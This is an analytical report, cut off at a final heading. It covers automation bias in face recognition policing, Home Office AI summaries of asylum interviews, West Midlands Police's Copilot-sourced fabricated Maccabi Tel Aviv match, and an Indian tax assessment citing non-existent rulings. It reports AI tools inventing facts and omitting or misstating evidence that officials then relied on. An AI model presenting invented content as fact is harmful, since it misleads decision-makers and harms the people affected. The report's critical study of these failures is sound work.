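Qeyeon Tolbert used this argument in a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio. According to the ACLU of Ohio, a face search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", and the police focused on Tolbert and obtained a warrant to search his home without mentioning the technology. The trial judge threw out the evidence they found, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 (ACLU of Ohio, *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*). The appeals court held that the police had not violated Tolbert's right to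 a truthful warrant application, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, which criticises the ruling.

Tolbert's case was about a search, and an arrest may require stronger evidence. Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that the Supreme Court implicitly considers how far the police intruded on a person's privacy or liberty when it decides whether they had probable cause. If she is right, the same match might justify a limited search but not an arrest.

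### The case for using face recognition

Police defend face recognition as a way to give investigators somewhere to start. When investigators have a picture but no name, they may have no other lead, and a list of 100 people is far easier to investigate than one of 10 million. A model policy for Kentucky police, published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), says that face recognition helps officers investigate crime and increases public safety, but that a match does not establish probable cause by itself.

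Tolbert's case illustrates the benefit that supporters see in face searches. The search gave the police a suspect in a killing, and prosecutors charged him with murder after officers found evidence in his home. A ban on face searches might have left the police without that evidence, although neither the evidence nor the charge proves that he is guilty.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Detroit police must report each year how many investigations the technology assisted. That number will include cases they would have solved anyway, so it will overstate what the technology adds. A better measure would compare similar cases with and without a search and count both the offenders caught and the innocent people arrested.

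Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, and most of the algorithms tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have shown some demographic bias, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. But if police search a database of arrest photographs, only people in it can be mistakenly matched, so groups that police arrest more often face more of the risk.

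Supporters can fairly say that police could have prevented many of these arrests by treating the match as a lead. But the Florence Police Department, where Kilmer works, already had a policy requiring this, according to Osorio's complaint. In Skitka's experiments, telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions did not reduce their errors either. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports. Such a law could give judges a reason to ask for other evidence before signing.

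## AI summaries in British asylum decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a rule like the one at the Florence Police Department in Kentucky. Its caseworkers may use AI to help them decide asylum claims, but may not decide a claim on the AI's output alone. Their two AI tools write summaries and do not recommend granting or refusing asylum. A caseworker who reads a wrong summary may not realise that there is anything to disagree with.

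### Two tools for long documents

Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a caseworker considers a refugee claim in two stages. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would face persecution and lack protection after going back. For both decisions, the caseworker relies mainly on what the applicant said at interview and on the Home Office's published notes about conditions in each country.

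The first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The second, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat tool that finds and summarises the country notes. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, both run on GPT-4o, the model that the doctors in the Pakistani trial used. All caseworkers have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the interview tool since April 2026.

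The Home Office introduced the AI tools to speed up asylum decisions. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision. The Home Office has always maintained that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". In October 2026 a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

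### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024, comparing caseworkers who had a tool with others who worked as usual. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the interview tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts. That implies about 72 minutes per case without the tool and 49 with it. The policy tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 during the writing of the decision. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices that were available, so other offices might save more or less.

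Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers decided those claims without the tool. The pilot therefore shows how caseworkers performed with approved summaries. It does not show how often they would notice a faulty summary, because they never received the rejected ones.

The interview summaries did not say where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot version simple, and some caseworkers said that this reduced the time they saved. Someone who doubts a sentence in a summary may have to search 50 pages for its source. By contrast, users of the policy tool reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

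To measure the quality of decisions, assessors reviewed a sample from each group and recorded whether each decision was "sustained", which seems to mean that they upheld it. The proportions were similar with and without the interview tool, and none of the recorded reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. But the Home Office published neither these proportions nor the sample size. The interview pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If assessors had reviewed all of these and upheld 90% of the decisions made without the tool, the rate with the tool could have been as low as 83% without the difference being statistically significant. Assessors would also have had to go back to the transcript to notice that a decision had missed something in it.

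The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing caseworkers. None of the 11 who had used the interview tool felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. Yet 77% of those who answered a survey said it had helped them understand the case quickly, and it is hard to see how a summary could do that without being able to influence a decision. People's accounts of their own checking are also unreliable, as the pilots who "remembered" non-existent signs of an engine fire showed.

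The survey was small. About six of 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the interview summaries, and about two of 39 (5%) doubted the policy tool's accuracy.

### More failures after the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026, after every caseworker had been given the tool. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of them (22%) failed. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The two results are hard to combine because it is unclear what counted as a failure or how the specialists chose the 56. The second stage was not simply a recheck of the first-stage failures, since only 45 summaries had failed.

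If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first stage is probably between 16% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. However, they may have used a stricter standard than in the pilot. The Open Rights Group objects that they checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 is large enough to estimate a rough error rate, but it doesn't protect applicants whose summaries weren't checked. Specialists removed the flawed summaries during the pilot, but now caseworkers are mostly responsible for noticing them.

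Less information is available about the policy tool's errors. The pilot measured how confident users felt but not how often the tool was wrong. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the tool had stopped.

### How a flawed summary could make a refusal unlawful

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* concludes that the AI tools used in asylum cases create a significant risk of unlawful decisions, and that failing to tell applicants about the tools is likely already unlawful. The opinion is not legally binding, and the barristers had only public information about how caseworkers use the tools. But it applies the main grounds of judicial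 review, the legal defects for which a court can set aside a public body's decision, to a system in daily use.

In a hypothetical case, an asylum seeker tells his interviewer that police in his country detained him for eleven days after a protest in 2019. On page 28 of the transcript, he adds that officers came to his mother's house last month and asked where he was. A caseworker later refuses his claim.

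**A relevant fact ignored.** Suppose the summary leaves out the police visit to his mother, and the caseworker writes that the police have shown no interest in the man since 2019. Officials must take into account everything obviously relevant, and the recent visit is relevant to what would happen if he went back. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the caseworker must consider such a fact, even if the AI has already processed it. They cite research suggesting that language models can neglect the middle of a long text, which is where page 28 falls in a 50-page transcript.

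A refusal letter does not normally have to mention every fact in the file, but courts examine asylum decisions especially closely because a mistake can send someone back to persecution. They expect the reasoning to show that the official properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. If this caseworker's letter says that the police have lost interest, the caseworker evidently did not properly consider every such factor.

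**A material error of fact.** Now suppose the summary says that the police released the man after one day, and the caseworker decides that such a short detention was not serious. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if it meets four conditions:

1. The mistake concerns an existing fact or the availability of evidence.
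2. The correct position is uncontentious and can be verified objectively.
3. The applicant and the applicant's advisers were not responsible for the mistake.
4. The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The second condition would be harder to meet if the Home Office disputed whether the man had been in detention for eleven days. He could argue more narrowly that the caseworker was mistaken about what he had said, which the transcript settles. He should meet the third condition if the transcript is right, because he never saw the summary. If the transcript was wrong and he failed to correct it, his argument would be weaker.

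A mistake of this kind appeared in a real refusal letter to a Moroccan woman, who had said that her husband, whom she described as a powerful criminal, might kill her if she returned. The Home Office cited a July 2021 country policy note that supposedly showed Morocco could protect her. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, an Upper Tribunal judge concluded that the note apparently never existed, after finding no trace of it in public records. The Home Office's own country information team could not confirm its existence either.

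An invented document is consistent with a hallucination, meaning false content that a generative AI presents as fact. But a caseworker could also have confused the note with another document or copied the reference from an old letter. Whatever the cause, the Home Office had relied on evidence it could not produce.

Suppose a manager tells caseworkers to refuse every claim from a country where, according to the policy tool, police protection is adequate. A caseworker who obeys without considering whether those police would protect the claimant has **fettered their discretion**. Under the House of Lords' 1970 decision in *British Oxygen*, a public body may have a policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

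Allen, Masters and Jackson think caseworkers do not currently appear to be fettering their discretion or handing the decision to the AI, because they use the tools as aids. That could change if caseworkers began to treat the output as settling the claim. The interview tool makes ordinary fettering less likely because it doesn't recommend a result. But a caseworker could use independent judgement and still reach the wrong decision because the summary omitted the police visit.

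**Breach of the duty of inquiry.** The caseworker might notice that the summary mentions "further police contact" without a date or details. Under the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords case, an official must take reasonable steps to find the information needed for the decision. Opening the transcript is easy, so refusing the claim without opening it would be hard to defend.

According to the opinion, this duty also covers the Home Office's decision to use the tools at all. It says the department should have assessed how often the tools are wrong, whether they make decisions worse, whether they disadvantage particular groups, and whether a safer alternative would save as much time. The department should also have kept monitoring all of this after the rollout.

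The Home Office has a reasonable answer to part of this. Courts let a public body decide how to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied that it had learned enough. The department ran pilots with comparison groups, had specialists check every interview summary, and sampled more summaries after the rollout. Its answer is weaker for the policy tool, because in that pilot the department asked users how confident they felt but did not measure errors.

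The sampling helps to show that the Home Office was monitoring the interview tool. But Allen, Masters and Jackson say that a department that has made inquiries must then consider the results rationally. The Home Office would therefore need to explain why it kept using the tool after finding a failure rate of 22%.

Under the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments, they should understand and reduce the risks of AI tools. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles. The barristers doubt that breaking these principles would in itself be unlawful, but they think judges would use the Playbook when deciding what was reasonable.

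**Unfair procedure.** The man can see the interview transcript, and Illingworth notes that applicants may correct it. But the Home Office does not tell applicants that an AI has summarised their interview or show them the summary, so he has no chance to point out that one day should be eleven. Allen, Masters and Jackson conclude that fairness gives him a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on his claim, to know how, and to see the output.

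This goes further than usual practice, because a caseworker who notes down the main points of a transcript would not normally have to send those notes to the applicant for correction. The Home Office similarly calls the summary an additional aid. The comparison with private notes is fair if the caseworker reads the whole transcript. But if the caseworker relies on the summary instead, it has in effect become the evidence, and the case for showing it to the applicant is much stronger.

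Human rights and equality law impose further duties. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, so the Home Office must rigorously assess whether someone would face either after removal. According to the opinion, the department can still use AI in that assessment with proper safeguards and human review. Under the Equality Act 2010, it must also consider how the tools affect different groups. The department says it completed equality assessments, but it found the interview pilot too small to test fully for differences between groups.

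### Whether caseworkers can save time and still read everything

Byline Times (2025) reported that the government told journalists the interview tool would save "44 years of time". Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that such savings conflict with the promise that caseworkers still consider everything. The barristers find it difficult to see how the tool could save any time if caseworkers have to read the full transcript to confirm each summary. Errors in the summaries can pass into decisions if caseworkers skip that check. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent, because there would otherwise be little point in having them.

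The Home Office said in response to a freedom of information request that the summary does not remove the requirement for caseworkers to review the full transcript. The minister Alex Norris told parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). But Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material. Both accounts could be true, since a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

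The pilot suggests that caseworkers could resolve the dilemma by using the summary to read the transcript faster. Those with the interview tool still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so they do not seem to have simply replaced it with the summary. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, which would especially help a caseworker who did not conduct the interview or conducted it long ago. Users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about.

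But skimming would also save 23 minutes. If a 50-page transcript took the average time in each group, caseworkers would spend 86 seconds on a page without the tool and 59 seconds with it. The logs do not record which pages caseworkers read or how carefully they read them. In Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi's prescribing experiment, people who checked less made more errors when the computer support was wrong. A caseworker who has just read that the police lost interest in 2019 also has less reason to look for a later visit.

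The dilemma is less serious for the policy tool. A country note covers many kinds of claim, and a caseworker dealing with a political protester may need only a few passages. A tool that finds them saves time even if the caseworker then reads them in the full note, which the Home Office says caseworkers have to open. An ordinary word search, which the opinion raises as an alternative, misses passages that describe the same thing in different words. The opinion also assumes that the policy tool gives no references, but the pilot's users reported that it usually did.

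Allen, Masters and Jackson suggest an index for interviews that lists, for example, the paragraphs that mention torture. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, so the index could not change eleven days to one. It could still leave out page 28, and a caseworker who read only the indexed paragraphs would make an omission error.

Even a small increase in bad refusals could cost more than the time saved is worth. The opinion cites a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. At an invented rate of £30 an hour for a caseworker's time, saving 23 minutes is worth £11.50. One extra appeal in every 350 cases would cancel that out, even without counting any harm to the applicant. The interview pilot had only 429 logged cases, far too few to detect such a change.

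So far, the national figures do not show decisions speeding up. According to the Open Rights Group's analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they do not prove that the tools slowed caseworkers down. Still, the minutes saved in a pilot are poor evidence that the asylum system as a whole is faster.

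### What an applicant has to prove

The man in the example would struggle to prove that automation bias led to his refusal. He doesn't know what was in the summary. If he obtained it and found that it omitted the police visit, he would still not know whether the caseworker had skipped page 28 because of the summary or had read it and forgotten it. A caseworker without AI can also overlook a sentence in a long transcript. Judges in judicial review rarely hear witnesses, so his lawyer would probably have no chance to question the caseworker.

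A false statement in a summary leaves better evidence than an omission. If a figure is eleven days in the transcript but one day in both the summary and the refusal letter, the caseworker probably took it from the summary. An unusual mistake is especially persuasive evidence, because the AI and the caseworker are unlikely to make it independently. This would show that the caseworker relied on the summary for that fact, but not whether they trusted the AI too much or had too many cases that day to check it.

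Applicants and campaigners also have trouble finding out how the system works in general. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the AI how to summarise an interview. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold information about how it evaluated pilots of its asylum AI tools. An individual applicant may have more success under data protection law, which gives people a right to see and correct their personal data. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply to these summaries.

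In most cases, though, the man does not have to prove automation bias, because the legal question is what was wrong with the decision or the procedure. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that the argument that an official overlooked a relevant consideration works whatever caused the oversight. The same is true of most of the other grounds.

| Ground | Main evidence | Does he need the AI summary? |
|---|---|---|
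| A relevant fact ignored | The transcript and the refusal letter | No |
| A material error of fact | The transcript and the refusal letter | No |
| Fettering of discretion | Instructions to staff, or a pattern across many decisions | Not usually |
| Breach of the duty of inquiry | What the caseworker looked at, or what the Home Office tested | Sometimes |
| Unfair procedure | The Home Office's admission that it does not tell applicants | Probably, to show that the secrecy mattered |

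Winning on one of these grounds may not be enough to have the refusal set aside. A court in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the unlawful conduct. If the caseworker also had strong independent reasons to disbelieve the man, his eleven days in detention might not have changed the outcome.

He may not need judicial review either. People refused asylum can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge can consider the evidence afresh. He can show the judge page 28 without having to explain why the caseworker missed it. An appeal can therefore correct an AI error even if nobody realises that AI caused it. Appeals do not show how often this happens, and they do not help someone who gives up after the first refusal.

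Automation bias matters more in a challenge to the system as a whole. A campaign group arguing that the Home Office made inadequate inquiries could cite the experiments on pilots, doctors and annotators to show that the risk was well known. It would not have to prove what any particular caseworker was thinking. The department would then have to explain why it asked caseworkers whether the summaries had influenced them but did not test whether they noticed errors.

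An official inspection could uncover more than an individual applicant can. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics, but has not confirmed an investigation. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. It could measure how often caseworkers notice errors by giving them summaries from closed cases that its specialists marked as failing, along with the transcripts.

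## West Midlands Police and an invented football match

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, who cover Birmingham, told a council advisory group that Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, had last played in the UK against West Ham United in November 2023. No such match took place. The police eventually traced the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, whereas nobody established where the non-existent note in the Moroccan woman's refusal letter came from.

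The group was reconsidering its advice that Maccabi fans should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. The ban stood, and some accounts, such as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi Tel*, treat Copilot's error as the reason. The dates rule out the simplest version of this claim, but the AI may still have had some influence.

### From the Copilot search to the ban

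Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reconstructed much of the sequence in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter giving the Home Secretary his preliminary views after 20 interviews and a review of about 200 documents. Details of the AI's part come from a letter to MPs by the force's chief constable at the time (Guildford, 2026) and from *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office.

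In the police's terms, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation and a silver commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager runs a Copilot search on Maccabi's last UK match, and the silver commander receives the result by email |
| 17 September | The manager includes the West Ham match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
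| 1 October | An officer asks Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | The police brief the safety advisory group and say they would prefer no away fans |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group advises that Maccabi fans should receive no tickets |
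| 24 October | The group meets again, with a written police report that mentions the West Ham match |
| 6 November | The match goes ahead without Maccabi fans |

According to *West Midlands Police*, Mahmood's statement to parliament as Home Secretary, Birmingham City Council formally made the decision on the group's advice, and the group acted on a police recommendation.

### Whether the AI caused the ban

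The group could not have based its advice of 16 October on a report it received eight days later. Cooke also found that the silver commander's briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate and that the briefing on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the gold commander's letter.

However, the police's own plans had included the West Ham match since early September. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. A better reason to doubt that the match mattered is that the police first planned to admit Maccabi fans, and changed their position only after speaking to the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford agrees that the information from the Dutch police was the "tipping point".

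Even if the match had been played, it would have been an odd reason for a ban. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read the passage about it to MPs, and Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* reproduces it. The passage gives the date and the competition but mentions no trouble. If Maccabi fans had visited London without incident in 2023, that would have been a reason to let them into Villa Park.

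Copilot's output about Amsterdam may have had more influence. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the police's key claims about the disorder there came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims appeared in the letter of 10 October, six days before the group advised a ban. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban on Israeli* (Harris, 2026) draws on the committee's finding.

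The committee does not say when the police ran the query. If they ran it before 7 October, it may have helped persuade them to favour a ban. If they ran it after the group's chair asked them on 9 October for a clearer rationale, it only gave them arguments for a position they had already taken.

The police might well have recommended a ban without AI. They had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including calls in some communities to "arm themselves" before the match. A terrorist had attacked a synagogue in Manchester on 2 October, and Legia Warsaw fans had caused serious disorder in the force's area in 2023. The committee accepted that the risk was real.

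The AI errors could most clearly have affected the outcome on 24 October. By then the Prime Minister had called the ban wrong, and the group's chair said it would use the police report for a "wholly fresh consideration". The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, says the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". This can only be true of the reconsideration. The AI errors may therefore have helped to keep the ban in place, but there is much less evidence that they led to the original ban.

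### The other errors in the police report

Besides the West Ham match, Cooke listed seven inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, all about Amsterdam.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
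| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver, and people also damaged other taxis |
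| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke did not trace any of these seven to AI. The Home Affairs Committee says the report's false claims about the fans were partly AI-generated, but does not say which. The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have been a human mistake. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned that number in connection with an Israel match in Paris, and Guildford later called it a "professional assumption".

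All seven errors made the disorder look worse or the fans look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced what the police told the group and how strongly they put it, and the committee agreed. The police's other inquiries were also one-sided. They did not consult local Jewish representatives until after they had recommended the ban, and they spoke to no foreign force except the Dutch. According to Black Country Radio's *Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in police chief*, Mahmood said that Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

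Confirmation bias may not explain everything in the report, because the police wrote it after the ban and under heavy public criticism. People who have to defend a decision tend to look for evidence in its favour, whether or not they misjudged the evidence when they made it. The committee says that the police selected evidence partly to justify the ban. Confirmation bias and the need to defend a decision both produce one-sided documents, but only confirmation bias could explain why the police wanted a ban.

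### How a false claim gets through because it fits

The claim about the river reversed what had happened. In the official Dutch reports, which West Midlands Police had reviewed, the person in the water was a Maccabi fan. An officer who already thought of the fans as the attackers would not find the reversed version strange, and so would have little reason to check it against those reports.

Checking only the surprising claims can make a report one-sided even if the AI errs equally in both directions. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 20 errors while helping the police research a club's fans. Ten errors make the fans look more dangerous and ten make them look less dangerous. Officers who expect trouble are surprised by the reassuring claims and catch eight of those errors, but they catch only two of the alarming ones. Ten errors remain, and eight of them exaggerate the danger. The officers'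 overall detection rate of 50% doesn't show this imbalance.

Each alarming claim that officers accept also makes the next one seem more believable, because it looks like new evidence that the fans are dangerous. Officers' expectations can affect what they ask the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for examples of violence by a club's fans will probably get them, though some may be false. Neither Cooke nor the committee quotes the police's queries, so it is unclear whether this happened in Birmingham.

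It is harder to say how much automation bias contributed. The police repeated a human mistake about 5,000 officers as readily as they repeated Copilot's invention, which suggests that they might have believed the same claims from any source. The commanders may not have known that AI was involved. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. A commander who thought that the intelligence manager had looked up the West Ham match without AI was trusting a colleague rather than Copilot. The manager knew about Copilot, so automation bias more plausibly explains the manager's mistake than the later ones.

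Confirmation bias explains the West Ham error less well than the river claim, because the match did not make the fans look dangerous. It was the kind of dull, precise detail that people rarely question. But confirmation bias may explain why nobody followed it up. Lord Mann told MPs that he would have expected the police to ask their London colleagues how Maccabi's fans had behaved in 2023. Officers who wanted to know whether these fans could visit England peacefully had good reason to ask, and the answer would have exposed the error.

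### The checks that failed

Police distinguish information, which is anything that might help them, from intelligence, which someone has assessed. Cooke found that some material in the 24 October report had not passed through the force's intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence in this operation did not help prepare the report. The force therefore relied on material it had not properly validated.

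Sending everything through that structure might not have removed the West Ham match, since an intelligence manager had found it and briefed commanders on it. A reviewer would have had to check it against an independent source, such as a fixture list, which would have shown West Ham playing the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

The force may also have overlooked the lack of any police record of a Maccabi match in London, which would have been a reason to doubt that there had been one. Guildford told MPs in January that an officer had searched the police's football intelligence systems, found nothing, and then turned to Google. His account should be treated with some caution, because in the same evidence he wrongly denied that the force had used AI.

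The advisory group was the last check, and its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police's account, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. That criticism seems fair for Amsterdam, but suspecting that a football match had never happened is a lot to expect of the group. Cooke also thought the police had argued so strongly for a ban that the group had little choice but to accept it.

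### What the chief constable told MPs

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the West Ham error came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had caused it. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and blamed an ordinary Google search. He said he learned about Copilot's role three days later, and he wrote to correct his evidence the following week. Another interviewee had meanwhile told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

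The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. But others in the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, and the committee thought he should have found out before he gave evidence again.

In a judicial review, a senior officer who honestly believed that nobody had used AI could have given the court the same wrong answer. In this case the use of AI came to light because inspectors could question the staff involved.

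### Inquiries, new rules and the courts

Mahmood said on 14 January 2026 that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days. The IOPC opened an investigation that month. In August it served notices on Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member, because it saw signs that each may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC is investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

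The inspectorate's final report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report calls for a government review of safety at public events and makes 36 further recommendations. One is that chief constables should introduce robust quality checks on any intelligence produced with AI. Another is that new guidance should tell members of safety advisory groups to declare any use of AI and have a human verify the output. With such a declaration in September 2025, the silver commander would have known that the West Ham match needed checking. West Midlands Police say they have since barred AI from this kind of intelligence work.

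No court is known to have ruled on whether the ban was lawful. Guildford mentioned a judicial review process to MPs in January 2026. Neither the inspectorate nor the committee had the power to decide whether the ban was lawful. *The Prohibition of Maccabi Tel Aviv Supporters from the UEFA Europa League* (2026) criticises the decision mainly on its merits rather than its lawfulness, arguing that the risks did not justify a ban and that ordinary policing would probably have been enough.

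A challenge based on the West Ham match would probably fail the test in *E*, because there is little sign that this mistake played a material part in the reasoning. The claim about the river would be a stronger basis. The Dutch police and the official reports agree on what happened, and a version of the claim was in the letter of 10 October, so the group's chair had it before the first decision. But the council could reply that the threat of violence from people in Birmingham would have led to the ban anyway.

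## An Indian tax assessment that cited invented court rulings

In October 2025, in *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment that cited three court rulings that did not exist. The court would almost certainly have set the assessment aside even if the rulings had been real, although news reports presented the case as one about AI.

### How the officer reached nine times the declared income

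KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared income of 3.09 crore rupees for the assessment year 2023-24 (a crore is ten million). In March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxpayers online, put the figure at 27.91 crore. The increase came from two additions, according to the court's order, which *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces in full.

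The smaller one, 2.16 crore, was for purchases from a supplier called Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries. The assessing officer disallowed them and wrote, as the main reason, that the supplier had not answered a notice. The tax department had sent the notice on 4 March and wanted an answer by the next day. The supplier had in fact answered on 8 March, 19 days before the assessment, in a 100-page reply that confirmed the sales and included invoices, transport receipts and tax returns.

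The officer had some reason to doubt the purchases. Inspectors who visited the supplier's address found no such business operating, and a security guard told them that industrial work there had stopped about a year and a half earlier. An officer who had read the reply might still have disallowed the purchases.

The larger addition, 22.66 crore, concerned loans from the company's directors. If a company cannot satisfactorily explain money that appears in its books, Indian tax officers can treat that money as income. The officer added the "peak balance", the most that the company had owed its directors at any time in the year, including what it already owed when the year began. For example, if a company owed its directors 20 crore on the first day and borrowed only 3 crore more that year, its peak balance would be 23 crore.

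The officer cited the three non-existent rulings to justify including the opening balance. KMG Wires' lawyer told the court that real rulings, including some by the same court, held the opposite.

### Whether AI invented the rulings

The order does not establish where the rulings came from. The judges said that the officer had to explain this, and then remarked that people tend to rely heavily on AI results. ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025) says that the court called the rulings "AI-generated", but the order calls them only non-existent. AI is still the most likely source, because an officer is unlikely to have misremembered three rulings that all supported the same point. However, the officer may have copied them from a colleague's earlier assessment without using AI.

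If the officer did get the rulings from a chatbot, using them was a commission error, and probably weak automation bias, because the officer evidently never looked for the rulings themselves. But the officer also overlooked 100 pages of evidence, and nothing suggests that AI caused that. Haste could explain both mistakes. The department gave a supplier one day to reply, which suggests it was in a hurry.

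### Defects that were enough without the invented rulings

The court held that the assessment breached natural justice, which requires officials to tell people the case against them and consider their answer. The officer ignored the supplier's reply about the purchases, for which the department apologised. For the loans, the officer never sent KMG Wires a show-cause notice, which would have described the proposed addition and invited objections, and never showed how the addition had been calculated.

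Neither defect depends on the invented rulings. The department told the court that it had corrected the references in a separate order in September 2025 and that the addition for the loans was right anyway. Even if both claims were true, KMG Wires had been given no chance to object. The court therefore quashed the assessment, the tax demand and a penalty notice, although the company had also filed an ordinary tax appeal and judges often leave such disputes to the appeal process.

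*KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025), a lawyers' summary of the case, separates what the court held about natural justice from what it "observed" about AI. The court observed that officials with quasi-judicial functions, who decide people's rights much as a judge would, must not rely blindly on AI results and must cross-verify them before use, but it did not say how. To verify a cited ruling, an official would at least have to find it in a law report or official database and read enough to see that it supports the point.

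The missing notice also removed a check on the rulings. If the officer had sent KMG Wires the proposed addition and the rulings behind it, the company's lawyers would have looked up the rulings and found that they did not exist. The judges restored that check for the new assessment by requiring the officer to send a proper notice, hold a personal hearing and give the company at least seven days to respond to any ruling the officer intends to cite. The assessment must also answer all of the company's arguments.

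The judges did not decide whether either addition was justified, so the officer could make both again. The new assessment was due by 31 December 2025, but its outcome does not appear to be public.

### Why invented rulings get through

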